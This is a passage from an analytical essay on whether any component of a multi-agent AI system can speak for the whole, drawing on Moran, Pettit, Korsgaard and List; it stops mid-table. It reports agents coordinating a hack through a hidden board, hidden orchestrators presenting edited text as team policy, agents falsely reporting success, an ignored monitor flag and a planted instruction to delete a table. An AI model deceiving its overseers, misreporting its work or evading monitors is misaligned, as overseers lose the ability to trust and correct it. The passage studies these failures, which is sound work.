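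Another difficulty is that the words a system acts on may come from an attacker. An orchestrator might plan to leave the database alone, then read a web page with a hidden instruction to delete a table, and obey. It would be absurd to conclude that whoever wrote the page speaks for the system. The concept of a "disrupter" from Pettit's *From Language to Commitment* (2024) helps here. A gambler may know that a run of blacks doesn't make red more likely, lose hold of this in the excitement of the casino, and affirm it again once outside. The excitement is a disrupter because it suspends the belief, but the gambler can't offer a change of mind as an excuse. A planted instruction could count as a disrupter if the system went back to its plan and restored the table once the instruction was out of its context. If the system kept deleting tables in later runs, it would be hard to argue that the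 original plan was still its own.

### Why the parts need one answer

Moran and Pettit explain what it takes for words to settle what an agent will do, and Christine Korsgaard's work helps explain why an agent with many parts needs anything settled. Her *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) replies to Derek Parfit, who argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument and asks what makes anyone a single person even at one moment, given that a person is a collection of desires, habits and activities.

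Her answer is practical. When surgeons cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain, the halves can work separately under experimental conditions. Korsgaard asks the reader to imagine that they disagree about what to do and each sends its own orders to the limbs. The two sides of the body would try to do different things, and neither half would get its way. The halves have to agree because they share one body. Korsgaard adds that people who deliberate regard themselves as choosing between their desires for reasons, rather than just waiting to see which desire wins, and that they identify with that way of choosing.

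Groups can become agents in the same way. In Korsgaard's terms, a nation is a population with a shared history, and a state exists once citizens have adopted a way to resolve conflicts and make decisions. The citizens only have to treat certain decisions as authoritative, as the state's "legislative voice", and no extra entity has to exist behind the citizens.

A compound system has no body, but its components may share something that can be in only one condition at a time. For example, one subagent can't delete a table in a production database while another keeps it. But one subagent could skim its files while another read every line, and nothing would force them to agree on what a review involves. Korsgaard's argument therefore gives a system a reason to have one voice on some matters but not others.

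Components don't need a shared context to act together. Korsgaard points out that people with split brains function normally in everyday life, partly because the halves find other ways to communicate. If one half turns the neck to look at something, the other feels the tug and looks too. A locked file could similarly coordinate two subagents that never exchange a message.

Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that Kantian replies to Parfit, which include Korsgaard's, fail. The second view could survive even if they do, because it doesn't need a theory of what makes a human being one person. It needs only the weaker claim that components that share a database must somehow settle what happens to it.

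### Testing whether a statement binds the system

The three accounts suggest a test. When a component says "we will not change the production database", do the other components then refrain? If one changes it anyway, does the system correct itself?

Good behaviour isn't enough to pass the first part, because subagents without the password will leave the database alone whatever anyone says. A tester could run the same job twice, once with the statement and once with its opposite, and see whether the subagents behave differently. The second part allows for lapses, since people also fail to act on intentions they have sincerely avowed. After a lapse, the system might restore the data and stop the subagent responsible. It might also tell the client that the plan has changed, which is the excuse still open to someone who has avowed an intention. If a subagent changes the database and the system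 does nothing in response, the statement was not binding.

Even an orchestrator with full authority over its subagents can fail to make the system act on its word. Its promise to a client has no effect on the subagents unless it writes the promise into their assignments. It may also never learn that a subagent has broken the promise. If a subagent returns "migration complete" without naming the database it changed, the orchestrator can't tell whether anything needs correcting.

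If the orchestrator passes the promise on and catches breaches, it speaks for the system on this matter. Pettit observes that a group under a single dictator may really be one individual who has got others to pursue that individual's aims, and this applies here too. "We" would then mean little more than "I", because the subagents would be more like the orchestrator's hands than its colleagues.

Now suppose the subagents can ignore the orchestrator. They receive messages from it and from each other, and follow whichever seem most useful. They might still leave the database alone nine times out of ten, which would make the orchestrator's statement a decent forecast. But the tenth time, the orchestrator could say that it had misjudged them, as someone reporting on others would. Another component might speak for this system, or none might. The answer could also vary by topic if the subagents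 accept the orchestrator's division of the work but ignore its rules about data.

A monitor that can stop a run has narrower authority. If it blocks every command that would alter the production database, it can truthfully state that the system will not change the database, and an orchestrator that announces the opposite is wrong. But the monitor can't make "we will finish the migration tonight" true by blocking commands. It speaks for the system about what the system won't do, while the orchestrator may still speak for the system about what it will do within those limits.

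Timing also matters. A monitor that stops the run after the change has not prevented it, and the data stay altered until something restores them. A monitor that only sends flags to a dashboard nobody is watching has no effect on what the system does.

### When the visible leader is not in control

On the first view, the component with the recognised role speaks for the system. The first two views would usually agree if that component also controlled the others, but recent evidence suggests that the apparent leader may not be the one in control.

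Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on another company. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. Grinbaum's *The Hermon Moment* (2026) interprets the episode using an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. One agent stood out as a coordinator and assigned a great many tasks, but it tried to delegate rather than control everything. The agents it assigned often delegated further, and it was not the main coordinator of the attack itself. Grinbaum concludes that it was "not the sovereign author of the collective project", and warns that people looking back may blame a visible leader who was not the main source of what the group did.

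The title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon before they commit a forbidden act. Their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so they propose the oath. Although he is their leader, he can't count on them until they swear it. Grinbaum argues that people like to give a collective a founding scene of this kind, but the agents' records contain no such moment, and the group's order grew out of thousands of small exchanges.

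Some of those exchanges did bind the agents. They developed markers such as HOLD and VETO, which gained force because other agents adopted them. In one case an agent promised to take part in a risky experiment for the group's benefit, then tried to delay. Another agent reminded it of the promise, and its written reasoning ended with a decision to honour it. This nearly passes the test, since it includes a statement, a lapse and a correction. But the promise and the reminder were between two agents, and neither had to come from the most prominent coordinator to take effect.

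Other agents disobeyed the group, which had no unified procedure for making decisions. An investigator who asked the prominent coordinator what the collective would do next would probably have got a well-informed forecast. Grinbaum's evidence is limited because METR used AI systems to help select the exchanges, and nobody knows how typical they are. Grinbaum also treats the agents' written reasoning as a record of the reasons they gave, which may not have caused their behaviour.

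In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) ran an experiment on hidden leadership with 365 sessions. Each session had a team of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and lasted 15 turns. Some teams had a leader that everyone knew about, which shared summaries under its own name. In others, the leader was hidden, and the four workers saw the messages it edited and redistributed as an anonymous notice, "Team policy has been updated". The remaining teams had no leader. Some teams of each type also received long ethical instructions.

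In 180 sessions, the teams discussed the demands of an automated system running their shared home. The demands became increasingly coercive, ending with one to expel someone into freezing weather. In the other 185 sessions, the teams reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 of those sessions.

A keyword search for signs that workers had detected the hidden orchestrator returned 16 possible cases, all of them false alarms. In the discussions with full ethical instructions, visible leaders said about 195 more words in public than their average worker, while hidden orchestrators said about 162 fewer. Private monologue made up 44% of hidden orchestrators' actions, compared with 11% for their workers and 22% for visible leaders. An observer who assumed that the most talkative agent was in charge would tend to identify a visible leader correctly but miss a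 hidden one. The set-up may partly explain this pattern, because the hidden orchestrator was told that members could not directly see its statements.

Fukui interprets the withdrawal as "dissociation" and measures it with an index that rises with private monologue and protective language and falls with sexual content. Teams with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than teams with a visible leader when both had the ethical instructions. The index counts words and types of action, so it is better evidence about how the agents wrote than about any inner state.

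Nothing in the code reviews indicated who was in charge. Under Fukui's keyword scoring, every team given planted errors caught at least one, whatever its structure. This is weak evidence of detection, because the same scoring also registered hits in all 60 reviews of specifications with no planted errors. But words tied to the two technical errors were much more frequent when those errors were present, so the teams do seem to have noticed them.

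Fukui did not measure whether the workers obeyed the policy updates, which is the most important measurement for the second view. The study shows that a hidden component can present text to the others as team policy without their noticing, but not that the text governed what they did. A direct test would be to change the content of the update and see whether the workers' behavior changed. The results also come from a single model, and Fukui had not planned the comparisons between individual agents in advance.

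### Commitment cannot change the past

The second view works best for intentions and plans, because a speaker with enough control can make a statement about the future true. It is much less useful for reports of what a system has already done.

Moran's distinction between deliberative and theoretical questions explains why. "What will we do about the seven unread files?" is deliberative, so a component with authority can answer it by deciding. "How many files did C open?" is theoretical, and the answer is still six even if every component accepts, repeats and acts on the figure of 13.

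Avowals of intention and reports of past events also allow different excuses. Someone who avows an intention can later say that they changed their mind, but not that the evidence about it misled them. Someone who reports a past event can say that the evidence misled them, as the orchestrator could by pointing to C's "done", but not that the event has changed since. "All 40 files were reviewed" therefore has to be judged on its accuracy as a report, even when it comes from a component that every other component obeys.

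A defender of the view can still argue that such a statement is useful as a guide to how the system will act. Pettit holds that people who sincerely assert something commit themselves to acting as if it were true. If the harness closes the job and sends the invoice, the system is acting as if the review were complete. An engineer tracing a fault would want to know that, because it identifies the false assumption behind the system's later actions. But it doesn't answer the client's question, which was about the files.

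A defender could also argue that the system can correct its work to match the statement. A system bound by "all 40" might reopen the job when it found only 33 file reads, and then read the other seven. The finished review would match the statement, but the statement would still have been false when the client received it. This repair may be good enough for a promise such as "you will receive a complete review".

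### The 40 files on the second view

The answer depends on what the system did with each message. If the harness closed the job because all three subagents had returned, C's "done" helped cause that, and it represents the system's position better than the orchestrator's summary does. If the harness waited for the orchestrator to declare the review complete, the orchestrator spoke for the system. The monitor would have spoken for the system if its flag had kept the job open, but the flag changed nothing. The trace's 33 didn't affect the run either, since no component consulted it.

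"Done" here can be a statement that the system will do no more reading, which turned out to be true. It can also be a report that C had read its 13 files, which was false, and the harness did not make it true by acting on it.

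## Third view: only the whole system can have goals to report

The third view holds that a goal belongs to whatever pursues it, which in a compound system may be the whole arrangement of models, tools and code. A component can control what the system does next without having any information about what the whole system tends to bring about. On this view, it can therefore describe its own assignment perfectly and still be wrong about the system's goal.

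This view depends on an account of when a collection of parts has a goal. Philosophers developed one for companies, courts and states, and computer scientists have since written a mathematical version with AI systems in mind.

### What makes a group an agent

A group agent is a collection of agents organised so that it forms and acts on beliefs and goals of its own. The philosopher Christian List developed the idea with Philip Pettit in their book *Group Agency* (2011). List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates their three conditions for an agent of any kind:

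1. It has representational states, which encode its "beliefs" about how things are.
2. It has motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals" about how things should be.
3. It can act on its environment on the basis of these states, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

List's example is a person who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and goes there to get it. But the conditions don't require a brain or a body. A company could meet them with a sales forecast, a profit target and a procedure for changing its prices when the forecast falls short of the target.

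Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent. List holds that when workers go on strike, the only agents are the individual workers, even if they share an intention and bring about a joint result. A group can also be an agent when its members disagree. Directors can fight over strategy for years while the firm keeps pursuing profit, and the firm still counts as an agent if nobody can explain its behaviour without treating it as one.

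The paper's main claim is that group agents and AI systems are two versions of one phenomenon, since both are goal-directed agents distinct from any individual human. List even calls group agents a special case of AI, with social rather than electronic "hardware". A compound AI system has features of both. It runs on computers, but assignments, messages and sometimes votes connect its parts, much as procedures connect the staff of an organisation. List was mostly thinking of driverless cars, drones and trading systems, and remarked that researchers studying systems of many agents seldom asked whether the whole system becomes an agent.

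In the 40-file case, something like a belief is easy to find, but a goal is harder. The harness might keep a task list that marks C's files as finished, and the system would act on that list. The harness also stores the user's request as text, but that text is a motivational state only if the system's behaviour depends on it in the right way.

### Where an agent begins and ends

Anyone who asks about the goal of the whole system also has to say what the system includes. Carol Rovane's book *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) argues that an agent's boundaries depend on its rational unity, not its physical parts. A deliberating agent pursues rational unity by resolving contradictions among its beliefs, ranking its aims and acting on a conclusion that takes all of them into account. On this view, several people who deliberate as one about a shared project can form a single agent. There can also be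 more than one agent within a human being, if parts of the person's life proceed from separate points of view that the person does not try to reconcile.

Korsgaard argued that the halves of a divided brain need one answer because they share a body. Rovane doesn't require a shared body, so her account can join components that have nothing physical in common. Suppose one subagent concludes that a file is harmless and another concludes that it contains a security hole. If nothing in the system registers the conflict, the subagents are not one agent, even if they are copies of the same model on the same machine. If the system treats the conflict as a problem and settles it, the subagents can be parts of one agent, even if two companies made them and they run on different continents. Ordinary code that settles the conflict would be part of that agent too.

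Some recent writing on AI reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering side. In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) notes that people use "an AI" to mean a set of model weights, one running instance, or a persona that several models share. Variengien finds all three unhelpful for questions such as who the other party is when someone makes a deal with an AI, and proposes thinking of coordinated instances as organisations. In *Compound Agents Agenda*, Gorbachev (2026) writes that an agent can include a model, a router that picks the next model or step, a harness and an interaction history. Gorbachev thinks it is far from clear which of these would be the agent's self, and complains that few people are running experiments to find out.

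*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. According to *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026), the essay describes an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it combines models, tools and stored memories temporarily and changes the combination as its context changes. Neely also quotes a passage that locates the intelligence of such networks in the rules, procedures and feedback mechanisms around the agents. If that is right, a network's goals may also lie in these procedures, which can't answer questions about them.

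But a multitude isn't automatically a group agent. The essay's line shows only that there are many parts behind one interface, which is also true of a strike committee with one phone number. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2026) describes a long tradition of engineers designing specialised components to work in a virtual organisation that appears to be a single intelligent agent. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was a coalition of question-answering components that competed to produce the highest-scoring response, but viewers heard one contestant. Because the single voice was a product of the design, it is weak evidence that the parts behind it have the unity that Rovane describes.

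### Three reviewers and one inconsistent report

A majority vote is the obvious way for a system to combine its components' judgments into one view, but it can fail even when every component is consistent.

In a hypothetical case, three reviewing subagents must decide whether software is ready for release. Each judges whether the tests pass, whether passing tests are enough for release, and whether release is safe. They all accept that release is safe exactly when the tests pass and passing tests are enough.

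| | The tests pass | Passing tests are enough for release | Release is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's row is consistent, but the majority row is inconsistent because most reviewers accept each premise and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two together. Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts where several judges vote on both the elements of a claim and the verdict.

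An orchestrator that reported the majority's answers would tell the client that the tests pass, that passing tests are enough, and that release is unsafe. No reviewer holds all three opinions, and none made a mistake in reasoning.

### The impossibility theorem

A better voting rule might seem to solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in "Aggregating Sets of Judgments" (2002) that no rule can satisfy a short list of conditions that majority voting makes look natural:

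- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of judgments that the members might hold, provided that each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity.** Only the judgments matter, and not which member holds them.
- **Systematicity.** Whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.
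- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

The theorem applies to any group of two or more members that judges at least two independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negations of these. In the example, "Release is safe" serves as the conjunction.

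The votes in the table are enough to prove the result for three reviewers. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of reviewers who accept a proposition can matter, and the same number must have the same effect for every proposition.

Suppose first that the system accepts any claim that two reviewers accept. It then accepts "the tests pass" and "passing tests are enough". Two reviewers also accept "release is not safe", so the system accepts that too and contradicts itself.

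Now suppose that two acceptances are not enough. The system doesn't accept "the tests pass", so completeness requires it to accept "the tests do not pass". Only Reviewer 3 accepts that, so one acceptance must be enough. But Reviewer 1 accepts "release is safe", so the system must accept that too. It then accepts both that release is safe and that the tests do not pass, which is again a contradiction.

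### Ways to get a consistent report

A designer who wants a consistent report has to give up one of the conditions. The choice of condition changes the report, even though the reviewers' judgments stay the same.

| Method | The tests pass | Passing tests are enough | Release is safe | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises, derive the conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systematicity |
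| Vote on the conclusion only | No answer | No answer | No | Completeness |
| Let Reviewer 2 decide | Yes | No | No | Anonymity |
| Answer "yes" only if all three agree | No | No | No | Systematicity |

Voting on the premises produces a report with reasons. If the client asks why release is safe, the system can answer that the tests pass and that passing tests are enough. However, the system approves a release that two of its three reviewers consider unsafe.

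Voting on the conclusion follows the judgment of those two reviewers, but the system then can't explain its answer, because the majority's opinions on the premises would support the opposite one. A client who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether to repair the tests or write more of them, and the two reviewers who object disagree about which is needed.

If one component decides every question, the result is consistent as long as that component is, but the other two reviewers have no effect when they disagree with it. Many orchestrators come close to this, since they read the subagents' opinions and then write their own. An orchestrator can do better than a fixed Reviewer 2 because it may weigh the others' arguments. But the report is then the orchestrator's judgment, and there is less reason to consider it the group's view.

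The unanimity rule suits a cautious operator because a single objection blocks the release. But it can produce false statements, such as "the tests do not pass" when two of three reviewers found that they do. Answering "not established" would be more accurate but less complete.

The designer even chooses which questions serve as premises. Suppose the harness puts two questions to a vote and works out the third answer by logic. If it asks whether the tests pass and then whether passing them is enough, the system reports that release is safe. If it asks whether the tests pass and then whether release is safe, the majority answers are "yes" and "no", so the system has to conclude that passing the tests is not enough. If it asks whether passing the tests is enough and then whether release is safe, the system has to conclude that the tests fail. The same three opinions therefore support three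 different reports, depending on which two questions the script asks first.

With one more premise, the system can reach a conclusion that every reviewer rejects. Suppose that release is safe if and only if the tests pass, passing tests are enough, and the team can also undo the release. Reviewer 1 doubts only the tests, Reviewer 2 doubts only that they are enough, and Reviewer 3 doubts only that the team can undo the release. Each premise wins by two votes to one, so a system that votes on premises announces that release is safe, even though all three reviewers think it is unsafe.

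List takes results of this kind to show that a group's attitudes can depend entirely on its members' attitudes without matching them item by item. So an investigator can't find out what the system concluded about safety just by asking each reviewer about safety and counting the answers. The investigator also needs to know what the reviewers thought about the premises and which rule combined their opinions. A program with access to all of this could state the system's conclusion correctly, although it would have no opinion about the release.

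### A test based on behaviour

A vote records how a system combined its parts' judgments, but most systems don't vote on their goals, so an observer has to find the goals another way. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on behaviour alone. Under this test, a group counts as a collective agent to the extent that treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does.

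The analysis starts from a causal game, which is a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. Each of these variables has a mechanism, the rule that determines how it behaves. A decision-maker's mechanism is its policy. Mechanisms can respond to one another, so a change in the environment's reward rule may lead a decision-maker to adopt a different policy.

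A decision-maker is an agent with a given utility (a number that measures how good an outcome is for it) if its policy is a best response whatever the rest of the system does:

F(c) ∈ arg max<sub>s</sub> E<sub>s,c</sub>[U]

Here c describes all the other mechanisms, s is a policy the decision-maker could adopt, U is the utility, and E is the expected value. The formula requires F(c), the policy the decision-maker adopts in situation c, to be one of the policies with the highest expected utility.

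This condition alone is too easy to satisfy. If U gives every outcome the same value, every policy is a best response, so even a brick counts as a perfectly rational agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs in at least two situations, given the same information when it chooses. A subagent that always stops after six files does not meet this definition. One that reads more files when skipping them has worse consequences could meet it.

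The other ingredient is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple model faithfully summarises a detailed one. Let V be the variables of the detailed model and V* those of the simple one. A translation τ turns detailed outcomes into simple outcomes, and a translation ω turns changes to the detailed system into changes to the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers,

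P<sub>y</sub>(τ(V)) = P<sub>ω(y)</sub>(V*)

Changing the real system and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as summarising the change first and predicting the result from the simple model. If the simple model replaces several decision-makers with one, and that one is an agent, the group behaves like a single agent with that agent's utility. Because the probabilities must match under interventions, a model that merely fits past behaviour can fail the test.

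### A goal that neither part has

The paper's central example is the actor-critic method, a standard way of training AI systems by reward. An actor chooses actions, and a critic predicts how much reward each action will earn. The actor is scored on the critic's prediction, and the critic is scored on how close its prediction comes to the reward that actually follows, so neither is scored on the reward itself.

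Some invented numbers show what the two do together. There are two possible states of the world, and state 1 pays a reward with probability 0.9, while state 0 pays one with probability 0.1. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8, and action 0 does so with probability 0.3. An accurate critic then predicts:

- for action 0, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34
- for action 1, 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

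The actor picks action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.26, and the actor switches to action 0. In both cases the pair acts as a single agent would if it wanted as much reward as possible.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the probabilities in their one-step version. A model with a single agent that maximises reward is a valid abstraction of the model with two. Earlier researchers had suggested the single-agent model without explaining what justified it. They were trying to explain why the system plainly behaves as if it had an incentive to influence the state of the world, when a standard method for reading incentives off such diagrams implies that neither the actor nor the critic has one.

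If the actor and the critic could both answer questions honestly, the actor would say that it picks whatever the critic scores highest, and the critic would say that it tries to make accurate predictions. Each could also truthfully say that it has no reason to influence the world. An auditor who collected these answers would miss the most important fact about the pair, which is the goal they pursue together.

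The proof assumes that both parts work perfectly. A real critic makes errors, and an actor that exploits those errors can get high predictions but little reward. The claim that the pair maximises reward is then only approximately true.

### When the parts don't add up to an agent

Components can also share a goal without forming an agent that pursues it. In another example from the paper, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 for both. But if both agents start at 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there.

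Two subagents could get stuck like this over the format of a joint report. Suppose detailed notes would be more useful than brief ones, but a mix of the two can't be merged. If each subagent expects the other to write brief notes, it will write brief notes too. Both could truthfully say they want the most useful report, and the system would still not behave like an agent with that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the result changes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Whether two agents behave like one can therefore depend on how they reason about each other, as well as on what they want.

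The paper also proves that a collective can't be a non-trivial agent in the simple model if three conditions hold: each part of the collective has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms; the simple model preserves every distinction in the information on which the collective decision depends; and every change to the simple model corresponds to some change in the real system. Roughly, parts that never adjust can't form a goal-directed whole unless the simple model leaves out some of the information they respond to.

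Such a result could be useful for safety. One proposal for supervising advanced AI has two models argue against each other before a judge, and it works only if they are really opponents. The paper suggests that such results might help show that the debaters have not become a single agent with some other aim. It doesn't test the method on language models, and current models react to so much of their context that the conditions may be hard to verify.

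### Countries that vote

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to test how well the single-agent description works when it is only approximate. Each country chooses a level of pollution. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total, and they differ in how much they care about each. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether they could predict each country's new choice by treating the country as one agent with its own preferences.

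They compared three ways for a country to decide. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, payments give citizens a reason to state their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. In median voting, it adopts the median of the levels its citizens prefer. Under a random dictator, it picks one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences.

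The researchers used 1,000 simulated changes to train a neural network to translate citizens' preferences into their country's preferences, then tested it on 500 other changes. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before the change. Errors are averages, summed over the five countries.

| How countries decide | Error when each country is modelled as an agent | Baseline error | Improvement |
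|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Success in the first row was almost guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a formula of the same type as the one assumed for the country. An exact single-agent model therefore exists, and the network only had to find it. Median voting is the more informative case because no such formula guarantees a good fit.

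The random dictator did worse than the baseline, even though the researchers supplied one of the model's parameters to give it a better chance. Some of the error comes from the lottery, which no model of this kind could predict. But the result also qualifies the lesson of the three reviewers that letting one component decide gives a consistent report. If a different component decides each time, the system can be consistent on every occasion and still have no stable goal across occasions. This might be true of a compound system that routes each request to whichever model is available, in which case a component that stated "the system's goal" would be describing something that doesn't exist.

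### Whether the system's goal is only a shorthand

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that any system has a goal. The simplest version of the objection is that talk of a group's goals is shorthand for talk of its members' goals. In List's example, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" would just mean that its managers, directors or shareholders intend this. The actor-critic pair is a difficulty for this version, since neither member has the goal attributed to the pair. The sceptic could answer that the engineer who connected them has it. That works for an actor-critic system, but not for agents that fall into a pattern nobody planned, which is the case that worries Jørgensen and colleagues most.

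A more careful sceptic treats the system's goal as a predictive shorthand. On this account, "the pair maximises reward" summarises many facts about what the parts will do, and nothing in the world has reward as its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues allow this reading. They say they don't claim to capture everything in the philosophical concept of agency, and they present the single-agent model partly as a way to save computation.

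List replies that scientists believe in gravity because they can't explain certain physical phenomena without it. If social scientists likewise can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, they have a provisional reason to think that firms and states really are agents. The reason is provisional because a better theory might explain the same behavior without that assumption.

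The argument is weaker for software than for states. An engineer can often rerun a compound system with one component changed, read every message and explain the result part by part, whereas nobody can rerun the Cold War with a different Soviet Union. Treating the whole system as an agent may therefore be convenient rather than indispensable. But explaining each run separately can miss what the runs have in common. Knowing that an actor-critic pair maximises reward lets an engineer predict what it will do when the rewards change, even if the engineer already knows its every prediction and action. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that human psychology is useful for the same reason, since it is much easier to predict people's behaviour from their beliefs and preferences than from their neurophysiology. A sceptic who rejects group goals because the parts explain everything would have to explain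 why human goals aren't also just shorthand for what neurons do.

Philosophers who accept group agents also disagree about what successful prediction proves. Daniel Dennett holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" as an agent is one by definition, which leaves a sceptic little room to deny that a predictable group is an agent. For List, predictability is only evidence that the three conditions hold, so we should also be able to find states inside the group that work as beliefs and goals. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) asks in its subtitle whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals synchronise their intentions, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Many compound systems might fit such an account, with components that coordinate closely and no further agent above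 them.

A more practical problem for self-reports is that behaviour rarely singles out one goal, since several utilities can fit the same behaviour, as Jørgensen and colleagues note. A system that aims for complete reviews will act the same as one that aims for reviews that look complete, as long as somebody checks every file. Only a situation where the two goals call for different actions can distinguish them. A component has no special access to what the whole system would do in that situation, so it would have to find out by experiment, as an outsider would.

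The third view gives a strong reason not to treat a component's statement of its own aims as a statement of the system's aims, but it doesn't identify what else could speak for the system. A component that had studied enough runs could describe the system's goal accurately, but it would not be avowing that goal in Moran's sense.

### The 40 files on the third view

The third view concerns claims about a system's goals, such as "The aim was a complete review," rather than claims about past events, such as "All 40 files were reviewed." The orchestrator might defend itself by saying that the aim was a complete review. That claim may accurately describe the user's request and every assignment the orchestrator wrote, but on the third view it is still not enough evidence of what the system was trying to do.

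To find that out, a tester would change the conditions and watch how the whole system responds.

| Change | If the system aims at a complete review | If the system aims at closing the job |
|---|---|---|
| C stops early | Another component reads the remaining files | The job closes |
| The harness refuses "done" without a list of files read | C reads the other seven files and lists all 13 | C returns a list of 13, whether or not it has read them |
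| The user adds 20 files | The subagents read more and the job takes longer | The job closes in about the same time, with more files unread |

In the actual run, C stopped early, no other component read C's seven files, and the monitor's flag changed nothing. This is evidence against a complete review being the system's goal, but it doesn't show that the goal was to close the job, because a system with no goal could have produced the same run. For example, C might stop after six files regardless of what the others do, and the orchestrator might write "all" whenever it receives three messages. If neither column predicted the system's behaviour over many runs, no statement of its goal would be correct, even a sincere one from the orchestrator.

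The failure would then resemble one that List takes from Pettit's work. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry blamed sloppy procedures throughout the company. The ferry could have become unsafe without anyone at the company intending it, just as the seven files could have gone unread without any component of the review system aiming for that.

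## Fourth view: the record outranks every component's statement

On the third view, an investigator finds out what a system was trying to do by watching how the whole system behaves. The fourth view extends this approach to everything a system reports about itself. The investigator treats any component's statement, including the appointed reporter's, as a claim to check, and takes the findings as the system's account. The evidence is the trace and the final state of the environment, meaning the files, databases or web pages the system worked on.

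The argument for this view is that a false report can look exactly like a true one. C would have returned the same word, "done", if it had read all 13 files, so a client who has only that word can't tell whether it did.

### Checking the result instead of the report

A developer tested how reliable agents' reports are by running a browser agent 160 times, with two models attempting each of four tasks 20 times. After each run, a program checked the web page against a success condition that the developer had fixed in advance and never shown to the agent. The agent reported success in 91 runs where the page failed the check. It ran out of steps without reaching a conclusion in five more, and it did not report failure in any of the 160 runs.

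The check caught every failure, but partly by definition, because a run counted as a failure if it didn't meet the check's condition. The rate of false reports varied widely between tasks. Both models logged in to a website correctly every time, but on a task that required keeping count, they falsely reported success in 38 of 40 runs. Reports can be informative when a failure is easy to notice. When the developer deliberately ended a login session halfway through, which brought back the login page, one of the models reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs.

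The final state alone can also mislead. In separate runs, a third model sometimes logged in and then clicked the link that logged it out. In one of these runs, it cited the reappearance of the "Login" link as proof of success. Someone who saw only the final page would conclude that the agent had never logged in, but the trace shows that it logged in and then out.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make a similar case about the tests developers use to compare agents, most of which report only whether the agent passed. A coding agent can pass by copying the fix from the project's version history, and an agent can fail because the test is wrong. The researchers examined an airline customer-service test for agents and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy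 the agent had to follow. Eight more had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average rate at which agents passed a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was likely, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent had failed, but the researchers also checked each task by hand.

For some jobs, the final state doesn't show whether the work was done. Reading a file normally leaves it unchanged, so the 40 files look the same whether the system reviewed all of them or none, and only the trace can show which happened.

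### What a usable trace contains

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, published a collection of 220 failed runs called TraceElephant, with a full trace of each. They represent the record of step t as

o<sub>t</sub> = (x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>, a(t), step_id<sub>t</sub>, agent_id<sub>t</sub>)

Here a(t) is the component that acted, x<sub>t</sub> is its entire input, and y<sub>t</sub> is its output. The last two items identify the step and the component. If the component used a tool, the record also gives the tool's name, arguments and output, and whether the call succeeded. Each trace comes with the task, the prompts and tools of every agent, and the system's code.

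The input matters because the accuracy of a reply such as "done" depends on the instruction it answers. When Chen and colleagues gave an AI investigator the complete traces, it identified the responsible component in 66% of failures and the exact step in 30%. With only the components' outputs, the figures were 54% and 17%.

A trace of a compound system also has to show whose instructions each component acted on. The invented extract below covers subagent C and omits event 1, the user's request.

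| Event | Who acted | Instruction | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
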